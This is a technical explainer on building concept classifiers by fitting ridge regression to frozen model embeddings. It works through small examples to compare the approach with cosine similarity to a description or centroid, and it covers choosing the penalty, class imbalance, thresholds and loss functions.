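# Concept classifiers fitted by ridge regression on embeddings, and how they differ from cosine similarity

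## What does it mean to define a concept by examples?

A concept classifier scores how strongly an input, such as a text or image, shows a concept, for instance how strongly a message expresses a complaint. It can be built with little effort from a handful of inputs that show the concept and a handful that do not. A large pretrained model turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Ridge regression, a form of least-squares fitting that keeps the weights small, then finds a weighting of those numbers that separates the two groups. The usual alternative, cosine similarity, scores an input by the angle between its embedding and a reference list of numbers, and involves no fitting.

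Examples can specify a concept when its name is ambiguous. For *Agile Modeling* (2023), Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues at Google asked fourteen volunteers to each build an image classifier for one concept. The volunteer who had "stop sign" counted only signs standing in traffic and rejected drawings, stickers and posters, though the phrase doesn't rule those out. "Gourmet tuna" is even more ambiguous, since a graduate student might accept a well-made tuna sandwich that a sushi chef would reject. Either of them could convey the concept by sorting pictures into those that fit and those that don't, which took the study's volunteers a median of 1.7 seconds per picture.

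### Embeddings and frozen models

The list of numbers is called an embedding. The image encoder in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), for example, produces 768 numbers per picture. Researchers also use a model's activations, the values it computes at some layer while processing an input, and this report calls those embeddings too. A single number in the list seldom means anything to a person, but the whole list can be read as a point in space, and its position relative to other points matters.

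Similar inputs tend to lie close together largely because developers train embedding models to put them there. The common method is contrastive training. The developer collects matched pairs, such as a question and its answer, and adjusts the model so that the two members of a pair move closer while unmatched inputs move apart. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives the standard loss, which for one input reads

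loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, kⱼ)/τ) ]

Here q is the embedding of the input, k⁺ is the embedding of its match, and the sum runs over the match and all the other candidates in the batch. The constant τ sets how heavily the closest of those other candidates count. The loss falls only when the match's cosine similarity to the input rises relative to that of the other candidates. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (October 2026) still uses a loss of this type based on cosine similarity, plus a term that spreads the embeddings over the available space.

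Without such training, closeness means much less. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) used cosine similarity to match texts to written label descriptions across 22 English datasets. It scored the results by macro F1, which combines precision (the share of a label's assignments that are right) with recall (the share of its true cases found) and averages over labels. Three general language encoders with no training in matching scored between 0.27 and 0.30, while the best embedding model reached 0.62. So "similar" means roughly whatever the developer's training pairs treated as a match, and those pairs often mix several kinds of likeness.

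Freezing a model means leaving its weights unchanged while fitting something on top of it. Each input then keeps the same embedding, so a user can compute it once and store it. This makes the approach fast. With stored embeddings, Stretcu and colleagues' prototype could search ten million images for useful ones to label in a few minutes on a single desktop processor.

### Dot product, length, cosine, centroid

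Suppose two complaints have embeddings of only two numbers, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3).

Their dot product is the sum of the position-by-position products: 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so a has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and so does b. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

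The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Whether ignoring length helps depends on whether length carries information in the model. Often this makes no difference. According to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, the company's embeddings all have length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. Ranking by ordinary distance then gives the same order, because the squared distance between two unit vectors equals 2 − 2cos.

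The centroid of a set of examples is their average, position by position. For a and b it is (3.5, 3.5). Longer vectors affect the average more, so many implementations scale every embedding to length 1 before averaging.

### Three ways to specify "this message is a complaint"

| Method | What the user supplies | What the items are compared with | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A phrase or sentence | The embedding of that text | A ranking |
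| Centroid | A few complaints | Their average embedding | A ranking |
| Linear probe | Complaints and non-complaints | Fitted weights | A score with a threshold |

Ranking by a description is called "zero-shot" because it needs no labelled examples. OpenAI's *Zero-shot classification with embeddings* (2022), a worked example for programmers, sorts 925 food reviews into positive and negative. It embeds the words "positive" and "negative", subtracts a review's cosine to the second from its cosine to the first, and calls the review positive if the result is above zero. Adding a second description is one way to get a threshold from cosines, and the user can move that threshold. Accuracy was 0.87, only slightly better than the 0.85 a program would have scored by always answering "positive", since 789 of the reviews were positive. Only 54% of the reviews it labelled negative were actually negative.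 Replacing the single words with "An Amazon review with a positive sentiment." and the matching negative sentence raised accuracy to 0.95 and that 54% to 76%. The wording of a description evidently matters a great deal, and the user can't tell which wording is better without some labelled data.

Sentiment is also an easy case. In Aarab's benchmark, the best embedding model scored 0.85 on sentiment and 0.37 on emotion, though the emotion datasets have 6 and 32 labels, while most of the sentiment datasets have two.

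A query can also fail because it describes a thing instead of giving an instance of it. In *Description-Based Text Similarity*, Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who searches for "an architect designing a building" and wants a sentence such as one about Frank Lloyd Wright and Fallingwater. The general-purpose sentence encoders of the time tended to rank sentences that resembled the query higher, such as a remark about architects and their clients' requirements. A search for complaints could likewise return messages about the complaints procedure. Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this by training a new encoder on pairs of descriptions and matching sentences, which is much more work than writing a query.

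Averaging examples avoids the problem because the reference vector comes from real complaints. Machine-learning researchers use the same idea to classify from very few examples. They average the examples in each class to get a centroid, then assign each new item to the class with the nearest centroid. *RepICL* (2026) describes one such method, SimpleShot, which subtracts the overall mean of the examples from each embedding, scales the result to length 1 and compares by cosine. Ranking by a single centroid requires only positive examples, but the user can't tell from complaints alone which of their shared features make them complaints and which are common to all customer mail.

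A linear probe takes negatives too. It is a linear classifier or regressor fitted on frozen embeddings, and it scores an item x as

score(x) = w·x + c

where the weight vector w and the constant c come from the fitting. Add to the two complaints above a polite delivery question with embedding (4, 1). Its cosine to the complaint centroid is 0.86, against 0.99 for the complaints themselves. The order is right, but a user who saw only the 0.86 could hardly guess that it meant "no". A probe with w = (0, 1) and c = −2 ignores the first number, which is large for all three messages, and gives the complaints 2 and 1 and the question −1. Zero is the natural cut-off. (These weights are picked by hand; how ridge regression finds them is the next section's business.)

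Users can combine descriptions with labelled examples. In a study by Stretcu and colleagues, volunteers began with phrases, including negative ones such as "canned tuna", which the system used to find pictures worth rating. Within five minutes, the resulting classifiers scored at least 3% higher than a ranking by cosine similarity to a description, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how precision changes as recall rises. The classifiers were small neural networks, so the result supports labelled examples over descriptions but doesn't show how much a linear probe would have gained. Lilac, a tool for cleaning the datasets that language models train on, lets users search by similarity to a query or teach it a concept such as spam by marking a few texts as spam or not.

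### Where probes and concept vectors came from

Linear probes began as a way to measure what each layer of a neural network contributes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, or "probe", to the activations of each layer of an image classifier, without letting the probes affect the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error on ImageNet's object categories fell from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block of layers, dropping at nearly every step. The later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a weighted sum can use. Every concept classifier of this kind depends on that property.

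Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, studied the probe's weights themselves. To define "striped", they gathered photos of striped things and a set of random photos, ran both through the network, and fitted a linear classifier with weights w to the activations x at one layer. The boundary between the two groups is where w·x + c = 0. Moving along the boundary does not change w·x, so w is perpendicular to it. They called this perpendicular vector, pointed toward the striped side, the concept activation vector, and used it to measure how much stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra. Some of their experiments used as few as 30 pictures.

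They also sorted pictures by cosine similarity to the fitted vector. Among photos of stripes, the three closest to a vector for "CEO" all showed pinstripes. Cosine similarity and fitting can therefore be used together, and the main difference between them is where the reference vector comes from.

Fitting a classifier to any two sets of pictures yields a vector, even if both sets are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeated the fit, typically 500 times, with fresh random photos, and kept only concepts whose measured effect on the network stayed consistent. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, list several ways of finding the vector that are in current use, including support vector machines (which look for the boundary with the widest margin), logistic regression and the difference between the two centroids. Ridge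 regression can be used in their place. The method is much the same for language models. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, fit a logistic regression to a frozen model's activations and use its weights, scaled to a standard length, as the concept vector.

### Comparing scores: AUROC

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, while a probe's score can be any number, so comparing the two requires a measure that depends only on how they rank items. The usual one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose three complaints score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other messages score 0.5 and 0.2. The complaint scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a complaint and another message, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect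 ranking gives 1. This probability equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives AUROC its name and plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every possible threshold.

If the scores within each group follow a bell curve, AUROC depends only on the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the formula as Φ(s/√2), where s is that ratio and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, a ratio of 2 gives 0.92 and a ratio of 3 gives 0.98.

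AUROC does not measure how good a particular threshold is, and it does not depend on how rare the concept is. If 10 messages in 10,000 are complaints, a threshold that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages produces about 500 false alarms alongside the nine complaints. The classifier's AUROC could well be above 0.95.

### The assumption of a single direction

All three methods represent a concept as one vector. This includes OpenAI's subtraction of two cosines, which for embeddings of length 1 equals a dot product with the difference between the two label embeddings. The methods therefore assume that the concept corresponds roughly to one direction in the embedding space, so that items further along it show more of the concept. The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and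 colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way.

The strong version is almost certainly false for today's language models, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, so no single direction can put them in order. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, including for sentiment, grammatical gender and the latitude of places, but evidence for one concept in one model does not establish it for other concepts or models. A direction that cleanly separates examples in one dataset may also fail in another.

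Sometimes a classifier fails because of how the user has defined the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to predict from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

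## How does ridge regression fit a concept classifier?

Ridge regression starts from labelled examples. The user gives every example that shows the concept the label +1 and every other example the label −1. The method then looks for a weight vector w and a constant b, the intercept, such that the score w·x + b of each example comes close to its label. It picks the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

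where xᵢ is the embedding of example i and yᵢ its label. The first term adds up the squared errors. The second is the penalty, which grows with the squared length of w, and the penalty strength λ sets how much that length costs. The penalty leaves b alone. Charging for b would drag all the scores towards zero and make the answer depend on where the embedding model happens to put its origin.

### The closed form

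For any w, the best b makes the average score equal the average label, so b = ȳ − w·x̄, where ȳ is the average label and x̄ is the average embedding. Substituting this into the objective removes b, leaving only w to find from the centred embeddings, xᵢ − x̄. Programs therefore subtract the average embedding first, find w, and then compute b.

Let X be the matrix with one centred embedding per row, and y the list of labels. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives a set of linear equations, (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, whose solution is

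w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Xᵀy is the sum of the centred positives minus the sum of the centred negatives, and XᵀX measures how much the numbers in the embedding vary and how they vary together. Hoerl and Kennard proposed this solution in 1970, according to Hastie's *Ridge Regularization* (2020). The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that few penalised methods have such an explicit formula. A program could also find w by gradient descent, which lowers the objective in many small steps. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) proves that these steps converge to the same w if they are small enough.

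### Eight examples worked by hand

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The second represents the concept, while the first is irrelevant to it and varies widely. The positive examples are (4, 2), (0, 2), (2, 2.5) and (2, 1.5), and the negative examples are (3, 1), (−1, 1), (1, 1.5) and (1, 0.5). The first number averages 2 in the positives and 1 in the negatives, but this difference is due to chance because there are so few examples.

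The average of all eight is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting it turns the positives into (2.5, 0.5), (−1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), and the negatives into (1.5, −0.5), (−2.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0) and (−0.5, −1). The squares on the first axis add up to 18, those on the second to 3, and the products of the two to 2. The positives minus the negatives give Xᵀy = (4, 4). With λ = 1 the equations are

19w₁ + 2w₂ = 4

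2w₁ + 4w₂ = 4

and the solution is w₁ = 8/72 ≈ 0.111 and w₂ = 68/72 ≈ 0.944. There are as many positives as negatives, so the average label is 0 and b = −1.5 × (0.111 + 0.944) = −1.583.

The right-hand sides are equal, so the two axes separate the class averages equally well. The second axis still gets 8.5 times the weight of the first, because examples with the same label lie up to four units apart along the first axis, and a large w₁ would push their scores far from the label they share.

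The positives score 0.75, 0.31, 1.00 and 0.06, and the negatives −0.31, −0.75, −0.06 and −1.00, in the order listed. All eight scores have the correct sign. Cosine similarity to the positive centroid would rank the negative (3, 1) above the positive (0, 2). A new item at (5, 1), high on the irrelevant axis but low on the second, scores −0.083, which is narrowly a "no".

### More dimensions than examples

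Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a user may have only eight examples. Without the penalty, many different sets of weights would then fit the examples equally well. For example, if there is one positive at (1, 0) and one negative at (−1, 0), the weights (1, 0), (1, 50) and (1, −50) all fit perfectly, because both examples are zero on the second axis. A new item at (0, 1) would score 0, 50 or −50, depending on which weights the program returned.

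Each embedding has 768 numbers, but eight centred examples span at most seven directions. That leaves at least 761 directions in which w can change without altering any training score. Hastie shows that least squares has infinitely many solutions in such cases, all with zero error on the examples. The matrix XᵀX in the formula then has no inverse. Adding λI raises each of its eigenvalues by λ, so none can be zero and the inverse exists.

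The penalty makes ridge regression set to zero any part of w that is perpendicular to all the centred examples, because that part adds length without reducing the error. In the two-example case, ridge regression returns w = (2/(2 + λ), 0). If part of the concept lies in a direction along which the examples don't differ, the fitted vector therefore contains none of that part, whatever the value of λ.

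Hastie also describes the penalty as the effect of adding fake data. Ridge regression returns the same w as ordinary least squares would if the centred data included one extra example per dimension, placed at distance √λ along that dimension's axis and labelled 0. These fake examples provide evidence of no effect in directions where the real examples provide no evidence.

Ridge regression shrinks the weights by unequal amounts in the directions along which the examples do vary. Along each principal direction (the perpendicular directions in which the examples spread most, next most and so on), it keeps a fraction d²/(d² + λ) of the least-squares weight, where d² is the sum of the squared positions of the examples along that direction. For the eight points, d² is about 18.3 in the wide direction and 2.7 in the narrow one. The weights in these directions keep 95% and 73% of their least-squares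 values at λ = 1, and 65% and 21% at λ = 10. *CAST* (2026), a method for adding new classes to an existing classifier, accordingly treats λ as the amount of evidence needed before relying on a direction. Shrinking the narrow directions more suits embeddings in which the wide directions encode the meaning, but in the eight-point example the narrow direction encodes the concept, so a heavy penalty does harm.

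### The dual form

Since w contains nothing perpendicular to the examples, it must be a weighted sum of them:

w = Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − x̄), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹(y − ȳ)

The dual form of the solution uses K, the n-by-n table of dot products between the n centred examples. It gives the same w but requires solving n equations instead of one for every number in the embedding. In *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) used the dual form for tasks with five examples and 72,576 numbers per embedding, which let them invert a 5-by-5 matrix instead of a 72,576-by-72,576 one.

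It also gives a second reading of the score:

score(x) = ȳ + Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·(x − x̄)

The classifier measures a new item's similarity to each example by the dot product of their centred embeddings, multiplies each similarity by the example's weight αᵢ, and adds up the results. A centroid would weight every positive equally, whereas ridge regression sets each weight to the example's remaining error (label minus score) divided by λ. For the eight points at λ = 1, the weights are 0.944 for (2, 1.5), 0.694 for (0, 2), 0.25 for (4, 2), and 0 for (2, 2.5), which already scores exactly 1. The negatives have the same four weights with a minus sign. For the new item at (5, 1), the first three positives contribute 1.653, −3.819 and 2.125 respectively. The negatives contribute the same sum as the positives, so the total is −0.083, as before.

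The examples that are hardest to fit therefore have the most influence. This is useful when they are borderline cases, but it also gives mislabelled examples too much influence, since they are usually hard to fit.

The w form is still better for scoring a large collection, because it needs one dot product per item instead of n. In the MIT lecture slides *Regularized Least Squares*, Frogner (2011) also advises against computing the inverse in either formula. Solving the linear equations directly is faster and more accurate.

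### Choosing λ

The user can't choose λ from the training error, because a smaller penalty always fits the training examples at least as well. They have to check the scores on examples not used in the fit.

With plenty of labels, the simplest way to choose λ is to set some aside as a validation set. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fit ridge logistic regression to language-model activations. They keep about 16% of the examples for validation, choose the λ with the highest accuracy on those, and then refit on the training and validation examples together. A user with fewer labels can split them into five or ten parts and predict each part from a fit to the others. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) describes this as the standard procedure in statistics. With only a handful of labels, it makes sense to leave out one example at a time.

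Ridge regression makes leaving one out almost free. The error on example i, when the fit has not used it, is

(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − Hᵢᵢ)

where ŷᵢ is its score in the ordinary fit to all n examples, and Hᵢᵢ measures how strongly its own label pulls on that score. For a fit with an intercept, Hᵢᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(xᵢ − x̄).

Hastie credits the derivation to Golub and colleagues (1979). We first fit the classifier without example i and call its score for that example y\*. If we then add the example back with y\* as its label, the fit doesn't change, because it already passes through that point. Because ridge scores are linear in the labels, changing the label from yᵢ to y\* changes the example's score by Hᵢᵢ(y\* − yᵢ), so y\* = ŷᵢ + Hᵢᵢ(y\* − yᵢ). Rearranging gives the formula.

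Take the positive at (0, 2). At λ = 1 it scores 0.306, an error of 0.694, and its Hᵢᵢ is 0.358. The leave-one-out error is 0.694/0.642 = 1.081, so a classifier fitted to the other seven examples would give it −0.081 and get it wrong. Repeating the calculation for all eight examples and several values of λ gives:

| λ | w | Mistakes on the eight examples | Mean squared leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
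| 0 | (0.080, 1.280) | 0 | 0.589 |
| 0.2 | (0.088, 1.195) | 0 | 0.582 |
| 1 | (0.111, 0.944) | 0 | 0.648 |
| 10 | (0.122, 0.289) | 2 | 1.104 |
| 100 | (0.033, 0.038) | 2 | 1.281 |

The best penalty in the table is 0.2, but 0 is nearly as good, and eight examples are too few to show which is better. They are enough to rule out 10 and 100, which turn the vector well towards the irrelevant axis.

Counting leave-one-out mistakes would be misleading here. Removing a positive leaves three positives and four negatives, which lowers the average label to −1/7 and with it the left-out example's score. At λ = 100 the weights are so small that this shift determines the sign of the score, and all eight examples are misclassified when left out, although the fit to all eight classifies six correctly. Leaving out one positive and one negative together avoids the problem.

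The shortcut saves a lot of computation. *Notes on Regularized Least Squares* (Rifkin and Lippert, 2007) stresses that anyone who can solve the problem for one λ can search over many with essentially no extra computation, because a single factorisation of the matrix serves all of them. The shortcut is exact because the ridge objective is quadratic. For ridge logistic regression, the same idea gives only an approximation, as *Optimizing Approximate Leave-one-out Cross-validation to Tune Hyperparameters* (2020) explains. The ridge shortcut works even as λ approaches zero with more dimensions than examples. The formula above becomes 0/0 in that case, but *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives a version in terms of K that avoids this.

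*CAST* argues for a default of λ = 1 when the embeddings have length 1, as those of the image-and-text model CLIP do in its pipeline. The eigenvalues of the uncentred matrix then add up to n, the number of examples, so the non-zero ones average 1 and the penalty is of the same size as the signal. Centring weakens this argument. If a typical pair of examples has a cosine of 0.7, subtracting the average embedding removes about 70% of the total squared length, which makes λ = 1 a much heavier penalty relative to the signal that remains. Programs also differ in whether they sum or average the errors, which changes the meaning of λ by a factor of n. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026), an untuned default lowered the accuracy of a logistic probe by 3 to 4 percentage points, so defaults deserve some suspicion.

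### Standardising the embeddings

The penalty applies equally to all the weights, so the result depends on the scale of the embedding coordinates they multiply. Multiplying every embedding by 10 has the same effect on the scores as dividing λ by 100. Many users therefore standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary by the same amount.

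Standardising the embeddings is equivalent to replacing the penalty λ‖w‖² on the original weights with λΣⱼ sⱼ²wⱼ², where sⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j. The same weight is therefore penalised more on a coordinate that varies widely than on one that varies little. In the eight-point example, the two variances are 2.25 and 0.375. Fitting the standardised data at λ = 1 and converting back gives w = (0.085, 1.135), so the second axis has about 13 times the weight of the first, up from 8.5.

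Standardising helps here because the concept sits on the narrow axis. If that axis held only noise, standardising would amplify it. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, conclude that scaling is part of the model and needs as much thought as the penalty. They concentrate on yes/no features, and find that a ridge penalty shrinks the weight of a feature that is rarely "yes" more than that of a common one. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier.

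Gao and colleagues standardise each coordinate before fitting, so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the choice of λ. They compute the means and standard deviations from the training examples only, so that no information leaks from the test examples. After fitting, they divide each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which gives a concept vector that works on the original activations. A standard deviation computed from eight examples is a rough estimate, and a large pool of unlabelled items would give a steadier one.

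### Unequal class sizes

Users often collect many more negatives than positives, because negatives are easier to find. The average score on the training examples always equals the average label, so with 25% positives it is −0.5. The scores shift towards the larger class, so zero is no longer a good cut-off.

Suppose the eight-point example had three copies of each negative. At λ = 1, the weights barely change, to (0.087, 0.957), but the intercept falls from −1.583 to −1.804. The positive at (2, 1.5) now scores −0.196, so a cut-off of zero misclassifies it as a negative. It still scores higher than every negative, the highest of which scores −0.283. AUROC remains 1, and a cut-off of −0.24 would separate the classes perfectly.

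Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Large Dimensional Analysis of Least Squares Support Vector Machines*, found an extreme case of this in a closely related classifier. They simulated 256 examples of 512 numbers each, with a quarter of the examples from one class. The scores of both classes bunched around 0.5, the difference between the two class shares, so a cut-off at zero put every example into the larger class. This can be fixed by moving the cut-off, or by changing the labels from +1 and −1 to n/n₊ and −n/n₋, where n is the number of examples and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives, so that the labels add up to zero. Liao and Couillet prove that the new labels only shift and stretch the scores, so the ranking stays the same.

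If one class has far too few examples, no choice of cut-off can make up for it. In simulations where one example in 32 came from the smaller class, the scores of the two classes overlapped far more than when the classes were the same size, because the average of so few examples is a noisy estimate of the class's true average.

### Thresholds for rare concepts

Zero can be the wrong threshold when the classifier is used, even if it was trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The score that minimises the expected squared error for an item is the average label of items like it, 2p − 1, where p is the probability that such an item is positive. A score of zero corresponds roughly to p = 50%, but only for the training set's mix of positives and negatives. An item that is 50% likely to be a complaint in a balanced set is only 1% likely to be one in a stream of messages where 1% are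 complaints.

False alarms swamped the real complaints in the earlier example, where only 10 messages in 10,000 were complaints. The problem remains at a prevalence of 1%. With 90% detection and false alarms on 5% of everything else, only about 15% of the flagged messages are correct. In general

share correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the prevalence of the concept, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half the flagged messages to be complaints, with detection still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

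A handful of examples cannot show whether a classifier meets that standard. At a false alarm rate of 0.9%, even a thousand messages that aren't complaints would produce only about nine false alarms, which is barely enough to estimate the rate. When the concept is rare, the user can set the threshold without labelling thousands of items, because nearly all randomly chosen items are negatives. The user can score a few thousand unlabelled items and put the threshold where only the top 1% pass. Reading the items just above the threshold then shows whether it should move.

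Ridge scores also need to be converted before they can be used as probabilities, because they can fall outside the range −1 to 1. Bertinetto and colleagues multiply the scores by one number and add another, learning both from data. In their experiments, learning these two numbers was important, but learning λ made no difference.

### Squared loss, logistic loss and hinge loss

Fitting a regression to labels of +1 and −1 may look odd, since the task is to classify. Ridge logistic regression and the support vector machine keep the penalty on ‖w‖² but measure the error differently. All three errors depend only on m, the label times the score, which is positive when the classifier is right:

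| m | Squared loss, (1 − m)² | Logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | Hinge loss (support vector machine), max(0, 1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 1.31 | 2 |

As the top row shows, squared loss penalizes a positive that scores 3 as much as one that scores −1, so a very clear example can spoil the fit. Suppose a ninth example is added, a positive at (2, 10), which shows the concept far more strongly than the other eight. At λ = 1, the weights change from (0.111, 0.944) to (0.185, 0.154), and the classifier now gets both (0, 2) and (3, 1) wrong. A support vector machine that already gave the new example a score above 1 would not change. Embeddings of length 1 limit this effect because no example can lie very far from the others, but raw activations have no such limit.

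Without a penalty, logistic regression has no finite solution when some w separates the two classes perfectly, because making w longer always lowers the loss. This usually happens when there are few examples and many dimensions. Gao and colleagues found that labelled activations are often nearly separable, which is why their method depends on the penalty.

Squared loss and logistic loss often perform about equally well in practice. Bertinetto and colleagues trained image networks to work with either ridge or logistic regression and tested them on distinguishing five unseen classes. On the miniImageNet benchmark, accuracy with one example per class was 51.8% for ridge and 51.9% for logistic regression, and with five examples it was 68.4% and 68.7%. *Linear Models*, in the user guide of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, likewise says to expect similar cross-validation scores. Hui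 and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared squared loss with cross-entropy, the usual generalisation of logistic loss, for training whole neural networks. Squared loss did better in most of the language and speech experiments, and cross-entropy did slightly better on images. This is indirect evidence for probes on frozen embeddings, but it counts against the idea that squared loss is unfit for classification.

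### Why a closed form suits repeated fitting

If ridge and logistic regression are similarly accurate, speed can be a reason to choose ridge. Logistic regression has no closed-form solution. The usual algorithm, Newton's method, solves a reweighted ridge problem at every step, so a logistic fit takes about as much computation as several ridge fits.

This mattered in few-shot learning, where classifiers learn new classes from very few examples. Bertinetto and colleagues trained a network to produce embeddings that suit a ridge classifier. During training, they fitted a ridge classifier for each of thousands of small tasks and adjusted the network according to how well each classifier did on further images. The explicit formula for the classifier's weights made it easy to trace how a change in the network would change them. In their timing test on 10,000 tasks, ridge regression took 57 seconds,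 logistic regression took 5 minutes 48 seconds, and a method based on centroids took 24 seconds. Logistic regression took only one Newton step per fit, but it had to fit a separate classifier for each of the five classes.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to text in *Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures*. Their system learned across many tasks which words to attend to, and fitted a new ridge regressor for each task. They chose ridge regression because it has a closed-form solution and its penalty reduces overfitting on so few examples.

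Researchers who probe a frozen model often fit a separate classifier for every layer and every concept. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), a study of models that steer robots from camera images and written instructions, fits a separate ridge probe for each combination of layer, model checkpoint, environment and prediction task. Concepts that use the same examples can share most of the computation, because XᵀX + λI doesn't depend on the labels. Each further concept needs only a new Xᵀy.

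The same speed helps someone defining a concept interactively. After each new label, the program can refit the classifier, choose λ again by the leave-one-out formula and rescore the collection. With a few dozen examples, fitting only requires solving a system of a few dozen equations, so nearly all the computing time goes into scoring the stored embeddings.

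## How does the ridge score differ from cosine similarity?

The simplest alternative to fitting a classifier is to average the positive examples and rank items by cosine similarity to that centroid. Ridge regression also uses the negative examples, an offset that separates yes from no, the length of each item's embedding, and the variation among examples with the same label. When all embeddings have length 1, only the negative examples and this variation can change the ranking, by changing the direction with which items are compared.

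### What the centroid leaves out

The centroid of the positives contains everything they have in common, including features unrelated to the concept. The complaints (3, 4) and (4, 3) share a large first number with the delivery question (4, 1), which is why the question's cosine to the complaint centroid was 0.86. Subtracting the question's embedding from the centroid removes most of this shared number and gives the mean difference (−0.5, 2.5). The cosines to this vector are 0.67 and 0.43 for the complaints and 0.05 for the question.

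Subtracting the overall average of the examples from the centroid has the same effect. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows this for FastCAV, a method whose concept vector runs from the overall average to the positive centroid. This vector always points in the same direction as the mean difference, and is half as long when the classes are the same size.

The offset is the constant b in the ridge score. It doesn't affect how items are ranked, but it determines which ones count as positive. Carmichael and Marron (2017) point out in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* that two classifiers with the same direction but different offsets can therefore give different answers. The usual cut-off for a mean difference is the midpoint between the two centroids. Treder (2018) shows in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional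 spaces* that the ridge score is zero at this midpoint only if the classes are equally large. In the earlier example with three copies of each negative, the midpoint has a ridge score of −0.24, the cut-off that separated the classes.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of embeddings, and *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) warns that this may be undesirable if length encodes something like confidence. Whether it does depends on how the model was trained. For *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026), Feng and Watanabe trained search models with cosine similarity and with variants that kept the length of the query embedding, the document embedding or both. In one model, Contriever, keeping the document embedding's length improved rankings by 1 to 2% on data like the training data. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, it raised the ranking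 score from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100. In a search model built from the general language model Qwen3-0.6B, the document embedding's length never came to carry useful information, and using it made rankings worse. A user who doesn't know what length means in a model can scale the embeddings to length 1 before fitting the classifier.

Finally, a class average doesn't record how far the examples in that class lie from it, or in which directions. Ridge regression accounts for this variation within each class through the matrix XᵀX.

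### The ridge score as a cosine

The dot product w·x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w). For embeddings of length 1, the ridge score is therefore

score(x) = ‖w‖ · cos(x, w) + b

When embeddings have unit length, ranking items by ridge score is the same as ranking them by cosine similarity to w, because ‖w‖ and b are the same for every item. The score is above zero when the cosine is above −b/‖w‖. A ridge classifier on these embeddings is therefore a cosine search whose query vector and cut-off come from labelled examples. Software that searches stored embeddings by cosine can also rank them by ridge score if the user enters w as the query. If the classifier was fitted on standardised coordinates, the user first needs to convert the weights back to the original coordinates.

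When embeddings vary in length, the ridge score also multiplies each cosine by the embedding's length, ‖x‖. The length of the reference vector does not affect the ranking, as Feng and Watanabe note, because it multiplies every item's score by the same amount.

### Two items that the centroid ranks wrongly

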